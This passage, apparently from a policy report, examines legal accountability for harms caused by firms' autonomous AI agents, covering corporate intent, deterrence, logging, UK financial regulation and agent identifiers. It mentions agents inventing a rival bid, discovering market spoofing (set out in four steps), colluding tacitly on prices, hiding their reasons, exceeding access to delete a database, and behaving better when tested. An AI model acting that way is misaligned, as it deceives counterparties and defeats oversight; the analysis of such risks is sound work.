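If the firm votes on the two questions separately and deploys the agent when both pass, it goes ahead even though two of the three managers would have refused. The decision comes from the firm's procedure and cannot be inferred from the managers' individual views. List and Pettit hold that a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge what is at stake and controls what it does. Most companies meet these conditions. In 2021 List suggested that regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if it can function as a moral agent or someone has accepted liability for it.

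The political theorist Dennis Thompson, who described the problem of many hands in 1980, was wary of blaming organisations as a whole because he thought it let individuals off too easily. He wanted to trace each official's contribution.

The sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* in 1987, which killed nearly 200 people, shows why both approaches matter. A crew member was asleep when he should have closed the doors, nobody checked them, and the ship had no light to warn the captain that they were open. Several people were at fault, and it was hard to work out how much each had contributed. A manslaughter case against the ferry company collapsed in 1990 because English law required proof that someone senior enough to embody the company was personally guilty. Parliament changed the law in 2007 so that courts can convict an organisation if gross failures in its management cause a death.

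If lawmakers allow it, a court can therefore hold the water-heater maker responsible without finding a guilty manager. Thompson's concern is a good reason to name an executive as well, since a fine on the firm falls on its shareholders.

### Five places where accountability can fail

An accountability gap can exist even when someone deserves blame, because a victim also needs a defendant, proof and a remedy. The law often provides for more of these than victims get in practice.

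| Possible gap | On paper | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| The law names nobody | Mostly closed, except where the harmful conduct is legal | Victims may not know which firm was behind the agent |
| Nobody had the required intent | Open for many kinds of fraud, manipulation and crime | Open, and a firm may gain by not knowing |
| Nobody has the evidence | Partly closed, because courts can order firms to hand over records | Open if the firm has deleted its logs |
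| Nobody can pay | Open, unless the law requires insurance | Open if the firm is insolvent or its policy excludes AI |
| The harm is spread too thinly | Partly closed by group lawsuits and public regulators | Often open |

Contract law attributes the steel order to the firm, and California's AB 316 stops the firm from blaming the software in court. But no rule covers some harms, such as the high prices that result when two agents collude tacitly. In other cases the law would make someone liable, but nobody knows whom to accuse. More than a year after the CiviClick emails about gas heaters, the public still doesn't know who paid for them.

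Evidence is a more ordinary problem. The steel supplier has the message with the invented bid, but it needs the firm's records to prove carelessness. US firms must generally preserve records once they expect a lawsuit, but before that they may delete logs on a regular schedule unless a special rule applies. If the firm deletes its logs after 30 days and the supplier learns the truth after six months, the best evidence may be gone even though no one broke the law. Running the agent again won't replace that evidence, because the agent may respond differently.

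Small losses cause a different difficulty. Suppose a sales agent's false claims cost each of 200,000 households $15. The total is $3 million, but nobody hires a lawyer over $15. In a class action, one lawsuit covers everyone, and a lawyer who received 25% of the damages would earn $750,000. But the firm's terms of sale may require each customer to go to private arbitration alone, which the US Supreme Court allowed in a 2011 case about mobile phone contracts. Voters whom the campaigning agent deceives are in an even weaker position, because they have usually lost no money and so depend on a public authority to act.

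### What counts as scienter

Not every rule requires scienter, and those that do differ in how much knowledge or intent a prosecutor or regulator has to prove.

| State of mind | What it means | A US rule that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The person meant to do it | The ban on spoofing, which is placing an order while intending to cancel it |
| Knowledge | The person was aware of the facts | California's ban on knowingly using AI to fake comments to agencies |
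| Recklessness | The person ignored a known or obvious danger | Securities fraud, in most federal courts |
| Negligence | The person took less care than a reasonable person would | Some civil fraud claims by the SEC |
| None | The person's state of mind does not matter | The SEC's market access rule, which Knight Capital broke |

The copper agent could run into the ban on spoofing. Suppose it needs 16 futures contracts and finds a way to buy them more cheaply:

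1. It places an order to buy 16 contracts slightly below the market price.
2. It then places orders to sell 300 contracts slightly above the market price.
3. Other traders see the large sell orders, expect the price to fall and lower their own prices.
4. The agent's purchase goes through at the lower price, and it cancels the sell orders.

If the price drops by $10 a tonne, the firm saves $4,000 on 400 tonnes of copper. The agent could repeat this every week.

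Michael Coscia, the first trader convicted under the US ban, used programs to do much the same thing in copper and other markets in 2011. The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for software that worked like a decoy, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2017. The water-heater maker told its agent only to buy copper cheaply, and the agent found the pattern by itself. Other traders lose just as much, but a prosecutor has no request for a decoy to show a jury.

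Under a doctrine called respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"), US law normally attributes an employee's state of mind to the firm if the employee broke the law in the course of work and at least partly for the firm's benefit. The law professor Mihailis Diamantis, writing for Oxford Law Blogs (2019), points out that this fails when software makes the decision, because an algorithm is not an employee and has no mental state in law. He expects firms to automate too early, since they risk less if an algorithm breaks the law than if an employee does.

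Lower standards of fault help in some cases. If the copper agent had spoofed the market in tests and a manager deployed it anyway, a regulator could allege recklessness under a separate US rule on manipulation. A manager who had never tested the agent would be harder to accuse unless the danger was obvious.

In Britain, since September 2025, a large organisation without reasonable safeguards can be guilty of failing to prevent fraud, even if its managers knew nothing about it. But an employee, agent or other "associated person" must have committed the fraud, so the offence may not apply if only software was involved.

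### Whose knowledge could count as the firm's?

One approach is to ask what the programmer knew, as the majority did in *Quoine*. This works if someone designed the software to break the law, as in Coscia's case. Diamantis thinks that usually no employee will have done so.

A court could instead add up what different employees knew. In 1987 a US appeals court upheld the conviction of the Bank of New England for failing to report large cash withdrawals. A customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than the $10,000 reporting threshold by using several cheques at once, each for less than that amount. The court accepted that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew. In the copper case, one employee might know that the agent cancels nearly all its large orders, and another might know that large orders move prices. Together they know enough to suspect spoofing.

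But neither employee meant to mislead anyone, and combining what they knew does not create that intention. Some courts reject the method for this reason. In 2010 another appeals court refused to combine employees' innocent knowledge to show that a contractor had knowingly made false claims to the government. The method also fails if only the agent saw the pattern, unless courts treat the contents of its logs as the firm's knowledge. Mik warns that the firm's knowledge might then extend even to facts the AI could reasonably have inferred.

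Wilful blindness covers people who avoid the truth on purpose. In a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe that a fact is very probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Suppose a compliance officer warns the head of purchasing that the copper agent seems to be spoofing. If the head of purchasing agrees that this is likely and switches off the alerts, a court could treat that as knowledge. If nobody at the firm ever looked at the orders, nobody formed the belief, and the doctrine does not apply. *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, another article by Diamantis, describes firms' incentives to know things as mixed, because knowledge helps them to prevent misconduct but also makes them easier to prosecute.

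Diamantis's own solution draws on the philosophical theory that the mind can extend beyond the brain to tools that help a person think, such as an address book or a calculator. In *The Extended Corporate Mind* he applies it to companies. A firm would "know" what is on its servers and "intend" what its automated systems decide. The test is to imagine that employees had done what the software did, and to attribute to the firm the state of mind it would then have had.

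This approach works well for the copper agent. Courts already infer a human trader's intent from a pattern of large orders that the trader nearly always cancels, and they could draw the same inference from the agent's orders. The approach also removes the advantage of replacing staff with software. *Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis, 2022) assigns responsibility to the firm that has substantial control over the algorithm and gets substantial benefits from it. In the steel and copper cases, that firm is the water-heater maker.

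The invented rival bid is a harder test. A human buyer who reports a bid that does not exist is almost certainly lying, so under the theory the firm would count as having intended to deceive, even if it had tested its agent thoroughly. Diamantis could reply that an employer already answers for a well-trained buyer who lies, and that companies have no minds of their own in either case. But the human buyer is guilty of something, which helps to justify calling the firm a criminal. If software produced the statement and everyone took care, a conviction would express blame that nobody deserved. The theory therefore supports civil penalties better than criminal ones, and it gives no reason to punish a manager who knew nothing.

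It can be hard to say what a company knows when its servers hold millions of documents. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) proposes formal measures of corporate knowledge that could produce audit records for courts. It applies them to actual knowledge, wilful blindness and recklessness.

Lawmakers can also avoid the question of what software intends. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation forbids orders that give, or are likely to give, misleading signals about supply, demand or price. Regulators can impose a fine without proving intent, although the most serious criminal penalties require it. They could therefore fine the firm for the copper agent's sell orders on an EU market even if no one had meant to mislead other traders. This closes much of the scienter gap for market manipulation. Doing the same for speech would be riskier, because fining every false statement in a political campaign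 could punish honest mistakes and discourage people from speaking.

### When breaking the law pays

A penalty that is too small or too unlikely will not deter a firm, even if a violation is easy to prove. Suppose the campaigning agent's deceptive messages help to defeat the efficiency rule, and its defeat saves the water-heater maker $5 million. The chance of detection is 10% and the fine is $1 million. The expected fine is 10% of $1 million, or $100,000, so the firm comes out $4.9 million ahead on average.

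The economist Gary Becker set out the general reasoning in 1968. If a firm gains G and the chance of a penalty is p, breaking the law becomes unprofitable on average once the fine exceeds G/p. Here that threshold is $5 million divided by 0.1, or $50 million. Better detection alone would not be enough, because a firm certain to be caught would still pay $1 million and keep $4 million.

The fine can be smaller if the firm must also hand over its gain when it is caught. The firm then keeps the $5 million only if it is not caught, so the fine has to exceed G × (1 − p)/p to make the conduct unprofitable on average, where G is the gain and p is the probability of being caught.

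| Chance of a penalty | Fine needed if the firm keeps its gain | Fine needed if it must also hand over its gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | More than $50 million | More than $45 million |
| 25% | More than $20 million | More than $15 million |
| 50% | More than $10 million | More than $5 million |
| 100% | More than $5 million | Any fine |

The chance of a penalty in the first column depends on the regulator both detecting the campaign and winning its case. If it detects 10% of deceptive campaigns but can prove scienter in only 40% of those, the chance of a penalty is 4%, and the fine would have to exceed $125 million to deter the firm. A firm worth $20 million could not pay that, so threatening a larger fine would not deter it further. The managers who make the decision may also have collected their bonuses and left before any fine is imposed.

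Real firms have other reasons to obey the law, including their reputation and their employees' consciences. Fines of this size would also scare careful firms into giving up useful software, because their agents might break a rule by accident. A smaller fine can deter just as well if the chance of a penalty is higher. Better detection would raise that chance, and so would no longer requiring proof of intent for civil penalties. In this example, dropping that requirement could raise the chance from 4% back to 10%, even if the regulator detected no more cases.

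## What oversight and transparency would narrow the gap?

A firm can prevent many of its AI agents' worst mistakes by building limits into its own systems, and good records help it explain the mistakes that get through. Those records are of little use to outsiders who can't see them or don't know which firm to ask. Researchers and companies have proposed agent identifiers, signed mandates, registers and certificates to help outsiders, but there is much less evidence that most of these work than that a simple spending limit does.

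### Limits inside the firm

The water-heater maker can start with a narrow mandate. "Renew the steel contract with one of these four suppliers" leaves less room for trouble than "reduce our steel costs". The firm can then add controls in its ordering system, where nothing the model writes can change them:

- **Spending limits.** The firm needs a cap on each order and another on the weekly total. With only the $1 million cap per order, the agent could place 20 orders of $885,000 and commit the firm to $17.7 million.
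- **Least-privilege access.** The agent gets only the access its job requires. It has to email approved suppliers and order steel, but it has no need to add suppliers, change bank details or delete records.
- **A loss check.** The system rejects an order if the price plus freight and other costs exceeds what the goods are worth to the firm.
- **Approval for unusual terms.** A manager must approve any promise of exclusivity or any contract longer than a year, whatever its value.
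- **A named owner.** One employee approves changes to the mandate, receives the alerts and can switch the agent off.

PocketOS lost its database because its agent could reach more than its job required.

A check helps only if it does not repeat the agent's mistake. When the steel agent ordered 10,000 tonnes instead of 1,000, the ordering system misread the unit in the same way and let the order through. A comparison with the firm's own forecast would have stopped it. None of these controls would have caught the invented rival bid, because that deal was profitable and within limits. To catch false claims like that one, the firm needs to check what the agent tells suppliers.

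Singapore's IMDA advises firms to give each agent its own identity, linked to a responsible person or department. The joint guidance that CISA announced in 2026 recommends starting with low-risk tasks, limiting agents' access and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. Firms face no penalty for ignoring this advice.

The case for hard limits rests mostly on logic, though brokers have also worked under such limits for years. But firms that set rules do not always follow up with checks. In the Bank of England and FCA survey that DIGIT reported, 94% of the UK financial firms that answered in full had firm-wide AI policies or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews.

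### Why nobody can review everything

Suppose the firm's agents complete 2,000 negotiations a day and a person needs five minutes to read each one. Reading them all would take about 167 hours, a full day's work for 21 people.

Those 21 people would still miss some bad deals. In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for target objects in a task modelled on baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Bad deals are also rare, so a reviewer who has just read 90 good ones is likely to skim the next. Airports keep screeners alert by showing fake weapons on their screens, and a firm could plant fake bad deals to find out how many its reviewers catch.

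The legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded in 2022 that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies can make flawed software look acceptable.

The firm therefore has to choose which deals to read. Suppose 40 of the day's deals are large, averaging $250,000, and the other 1,960 average $5,000. A fault in the agent spoils 5% of the small ones.

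| Deals reviewed | Time per day | Share of the money reviewed | Chance of seeing at least one faulty deal that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 167 hours | 100% | 100% |
| 40 at random | 3 hours 20 minutes | About 2% | 87% |
| The 40 largest | 3 hours 20 minutes | 51% | 0% |
| The 40 largest and 20 of the rest at random | 5 hours | 51% | 64% |

Reviewing only the largest deals protects half the money but would never reveal this fault. One reviewer who also checks 20 random deals has a 95% chance of finding it within three days. The figures assume reviewers recognise a fault when they see one. Random checks also make it harder for an agent or a manager to avoid scrutiny by keeping orders just below a threshold.

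A deal's value is only a rough guide to its risk. A person should review a $3,000 order if it promises exclusivity for five years, and should also review the first deal with a new supplier. The reviewer should read the messages as well as the contract, since the invented bid would not have appeared in the contract for 50,000 tonnes of steel.

### Records that let an outsider reconstruct a deal

The steel supplier's lawyers would want to know what the agent saw, what it did and who had allowed it to. A useful log therefore records the mandate in force, the model version, every message in and out, each use of a tool, the result of each automatic check and the name of anyone who approved a step. It should not depend on the agent's account of its reasons, which may be false, as it was when GPT-4 hid its insider trading.

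The supplier also needs some assurance that the firm has not edited the log. Software can provide it as follows:

1. For each new entry, the software calculates a short code, called a hash, from the text of the entry and the hash of the entry before it.
2. If anyone later changes a single character, that entry's hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it.
3. Every evening the firm sends the latest hash to an outsider, such as its auditor. The hash reveals nothing about the deals.
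4. In a dispute, the auditor recalculates the hashes from the log. If the result matches the one from that evening, nobody has altered the entries since.

This method cannot show that an entry was true in the first place, or that the firm logged everything.

Storing the logs is cheap. At 100 kilobytes per negotiation, 2,000 negotiations a day produce 73 gigabytes a year, which costs about $1.50 a month to store at two cents a gigabyte. Firms have other reasons to delete logs after 30 days, because the logs contain personal data and could help an opponent in court. A legal minimum retention period would deal with the concern about lawsuits. The EU's AI Act will require firms that use "high-risk" systems to keep logs for at least six months, but its list of high-risk uses does not include buying steel.

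### Named managers in British finance

Parliament introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime for banks in 2016, and most other financial firms have since come under it. Confidence in financial regulation was low after the 2008 crisis, according to the government's consultation response, *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), and the regime was meant to uphold individual accountability. Each firm tells the regulator which senior manager is responsible for which part of the business. If something goes wrong, the regulator can penalise that manager if it proves three things:

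- The firm broke a rule.
- The manager was responsible for the activity in which it happened.
- The manager did not take the steps that someone in that job could reasonably be expected to take.

The regulator does not have to prove that the manager knew of the breach or wanted it, which removes one obstacle when only software made the decision. The third condition also partly addresses Danaher's worry about scapegoats, because a manager who took reasonable steps has a defence.

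Regulators have already used the regime against a technology executive. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed and left many of them unable to use their accounts. Five years later the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure that the supplier running the system was ready. A head of trading who accepts a vendor's word that an agent is safe could face a similar case.

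It is harder to say whether the regime prevents misconduct. Fines like Abarca's are rare. When the Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated the regime in 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed said it had improved individual behaviour, but they may have been reluctant to criticise it to their own regulator.

No senior manager has a prescribed responsibility for AI, so firms must allocate it themselves, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Some in the industry say it is unduly burdensome to hold managers accountable for AI systems they do not fully understand. The FCA replies that it is reasonable to expect managers to understand them, according to HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026). The FCA's position is sensible if "understanding" means knowing what an agent can do, how it performed in tests and what would stop it. Nobody can fully explain how a large language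 model reaches a decision, so requiring managers to do so would amount to a ban.

### The Mills Review and the guidance that followed

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to study how AI could change consumer finance by 2030. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) describes five roles for people as AI takes on more of the work. An operator uses AI as a tool, a collaborator plans and acts with it, and a third kind of user takes its recommendations but makes the decision. An approver authorises actions the AI has prepared, and an observer watches while it acts within agreed limits.

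Mills found that the Senior Managers Regime still applies, and no firm that contributed to the review argued for changing the regime's accountability model. The regime is robust in the first three roles, according to TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, but comes under strain in the last two. Health & Protection quotes Mills as saying that the framework was designed for decisions "approved by people, with clear lines of accountability to named individuals". Accountability becomes harder to trace as AI systems gain autonomy, especially when models change over time and firms rely on outside suppliers. According to the survey, suppliers already provide 53% of the AI systems that UK financial firms consider highly important.

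Two of the review's seven recommendations directly concern accountability. The FCA should track how far firms move towards autonomous systems and clarify how the regime applies when decisions are spread across several of them, according to Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026). It should also use AI in its supervision to find patterns across firms that no single firm can see. That could help detect herding, where each firm's logs look fine on their own. The FCA has since said it plans to become an "agentic regulator" that intervenes faster, according to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*. It will then need to be able to explain its software's conclusions to the firms it investigates.

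Managers most want to know what counts as "reasonable steps". CMS's *The Mills Review* treats this as an open question. Brusnahan's *CFA Institute calls for greater clarity from FCA's AI approach* reports that the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, asked the FCA for a clearer definition. Parliament's Treasury Committee had asked for practical guidance by the end of 2026, including on the assurance expected of senior managers when AI causes harm.

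The FCA published the guidance, *AI in financial services* (2026), on October 19. It gives examples of good and poor practice and, according to a Latham & Watkins briefing in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), covers consumer protection, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, wrote in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the findings shed little light on what the regulator expects.

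A second set of expectations, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), followed on November 24. Albu (2026) writes in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if a supplier built the agent. Firms must be able to show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates and which controls would work in real time and under stress. Managers now have a better idea of what to document, but firms still have to judge how much monitoring is enough.

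Meanwhile, a government bill to remove the regime's more prescriptive requirements was before the House of Lords in July 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026).

The regime covers a broker that handles the copper trades, but not the water-heater maker. It also applies only when the firm has breached a rule. If two pricing agents settle on a high price without breaking any rule, no manager is accountable under it.

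### Letting the other side identify an agent

The FCA also expects financial firms to prepare for customers who use AI agents to deal with them. Albu reports that firms should work out how to tell that they are dealing with an agent, what its owner has consented to and what it is allowed to do. Other companies need the same information, but an agent's email usually does not include it.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan, Noam Kolt and colleagues, proposes identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs to make agents more visible. Visibility is one of three principles in Kolt's *Governing AI Agents*, along with inclusivity and liability. An identifier for the steel agent would be a code attached to each of its messages. The supplier could use the code to look up the responsible firm, the vendor, the model and an address for complaints. An investigator with legal authority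 could use it to find the matching entries in the firm's log.

Since 2018, EU investment firms that report a trade have had to state which person or algorithm made the decision. Only regulators see this information, so it helps them investigate but doesn't help the trader on the other side.

Companies that send bulk text messages from ordinary US phone numbers must register themselves and their campaigns with an industry registry, and phone companies block unregistered senders. So the phone companies know who is behind the water-heater maker's campaign texts, but voters who receive them cannot look up the sender. Opening part of that registry to the public could be one of the cheapest ways to narrow the gap for political messages.

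Experience with phone calls is less encouraging. Since mid-2021, large US phone companies have had to attach digital signatures to many calls so that others can trace them. The call-blocking company YouMail estimates that Americans received about 46 billion automated calls in 2020 and about 53 billion in 2024. These totals include lawful calls such as appointment reminders, and the 2024 figure might have been higher without the signatures. Still, being able to trace a caller does not help much unless someone acts on that information.

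### Signed proof of what an agent may buy

An identifier shows whose agent it is, but not what the agent may do. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which it announced in September 2025 with more than 60 partner organisations, is meant to prove that the buyer authorised a purchase. It relies on digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. Suppose the purchasing manager wants the firm's agent to buy 40 pressure valves:

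1. The manager sets the conditions, such as no more than $50 a valve and delivery by Friday, and signs them. AP2 calls this an intent mandate.
2. The agent finds a seller, which signs a list of the goods and the price. This is the cart mandate.
3. If the manager is available, the manager signs the cart too. If not, the agent completes the purchase under the intent mandate.
4. A payment mandate tells the bank or card company that an agent was involved and whether a person was present.

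If the agent pays $70 a valve, the records show that it broke its limits. The buyer, the seller and the payment companies can all check these records without trusting one another's logs. But AP2 cannot show that $50 was a good price, or that the agent told the truth while bargaining. It was designed mainly for shopping, and its list of partners does not show that it reduces disputes.

In a negotiation, proof of an agent's authority can reveal the most the firm will pay. If the steel supplier could read a signed ceiling of $900 a tonne, it would have little reason to accept $885, and the firm could pay up to $15,000 more for 1,000 tonnes. The firm could instead sign a statement that the agent may order up to 1,000 tonnes, without mentioning price. Cryptographic methods can prove that a price is below a ceiling without revealing the ceiling, although few purchasing departments have experience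 with them.

The FCA has asked financial firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent, and what liabilities they would take on. Its advice to consumers, described in Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026), sets out much the same choice as AP2. Consumers can approve each transaction or let the agent act within limits set in advance.

### Registers and certificates

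A public register would let someone who never dealt with an agent find out who runs it. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, has proposed that autonomous agents be registered and identifiable, much as companies are. An entry might list the owner, the agent's purpose and an address for legal claims. A firm with 50 small agents would have to update the register constantly, so registering the firm and the kinds of agents it uses would make more sense.

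*Position*, the 2026 paper on agents that make market decisions, calls for certifying them before they start work. For a pricing agent, an examiner could force a rival to cut its price and watch how the agent responds, as Tran and Yu did. This is one of the few proposals that could address tacit collusion.

A certificate for a model alone would mean little, because how a firm deploys a pricing agent can determine whether the agent competes, as Bichler and colleagues found. An examiner would have to test the whole set-up and retest it after every significant change. An agent may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

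The United States requires none of this for commercial agents in general. The AI AGENT Act is only a draft, but the US standards agency NIST began work on standards for AI agents in early 2026.

| Measure | What it records | Who may look | Gap it addresses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named senior manager | Who is responsible for each activity | The regulator | Nobody had the required intent | In force in UK finance, with few fines |
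| Singapore and CISA guidance | Owners, limits and approvals | Mainly the firm | Nobody has the evidence | Advice only |
| Activity logs | Messages, actions and approvals | The firm, and courts or regulators on request | Nobody has the evidence | Routine in finance |
| Agent identifiers | The firm and software behind a message | Counterparties and investigators | Victims don't know whom to accuse | In use for trade reports, with mixed results for phone calls |
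| AP2 | What the buyer authorised | Buyer, seller and payment companies | Nobody has the evidence | A working standard whose effect on disputes is unknown |
| Public register | Owner, purpose and contact address | Anyone | Victims don't know whom to accuse | Proposal |
| Certification | Test results for one set-up | Regulators and perhaps customers | Harmful conduct that no rule covers | Proposal for commercial agents |

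None of these measures makes sure that there is money to pay a victim, which is the purpose of compulsory insurance.

### Should an agent own assets?

A more radical proposal is to make AI agents legal persons with their own assets, so that victims could sue them directly. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider this status for the most sophisticated robots. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, and in 2020 the Parliament concluded that AI systems should not have legal personality.

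Supporters point out that companies are not human either, yet they can own property and be sued. A fund attached to each agent would give victims a clear defendant when the developer, vendor and deployer blame one another. It could also help where there is no deployer to sue, for example if someone releases an agent that runs by itself on a blockchain.

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant objected in 2017 that people would use artificial persons to shield themselves from liability. If the steel agent were a legal person with $200,000, and the firm were not liable for anything more, the supplier that lost $2 million would recover at most a tenth of its loss, while the firm would keep its cheap steel.

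The firm would also take less care. For example, the $5,000 fact-checking program prevents $16,000 of expected harm a year. But if the firm can lose only the agent's $200,000, the program saves the firm just $1,600 a year, so the firm has no financial reason to buy it.

Lawmakers could require a larger fund, or keep the firm liable for any losses the fund doesn't cover. But if the firm stays liable, giving the agent legal personality adds little that an insurance policy would not. When the agent's deployer can be identified, the case against legal personality is stronger than the case for it.

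### What transparency costs

Detailed logs should go to courts, regulators and auditors, not to the public. The steel agent's log contains the firm's price ceiling and quotes from competing suppliers. If firms had to publish such logs, rivals could detect price cuts at once, which would make collusion easier to sustain. In 1993, Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that customers actually paid for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to encourage competition. Average prices rose by 15 to 20% within a year, and the economists Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard attributed the rise to the publication.

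Privacy is the main concern with the campaigning agent. Its log contains what thousands of voters said about politics, so a regulator checking the agent's claims should see its messages without the voters' names wherever possible.

Fixed costs weigh most on small firms. If certifying an agent costs $30,000 a year, a firm with 500,000 negotiations pays six cents for each, while a firm with 100 pays $300. A small firm might give up a useful agent or, worse, keep using it without telling anyone. Lawmakers could require certification only for agents that set prices in concentrated markets or can commit large sums, and require only a named owner and a log for the rest.

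The firms with the most to hide are the least likely to register an agent or attach an identifier to it. They can run an openly available model on their own computers, where no vendor sees what it does. Regulators can still reach many of them through companies that agents depend on. A bank can refuse payments from an unidentified agent, and a phone company can block its texts. Emails to an air-quality board have no such checkpoint. To find out who paid for them, investigators would need a disclosure law that covers the campaign, or the power to demand the consultant's invoices.
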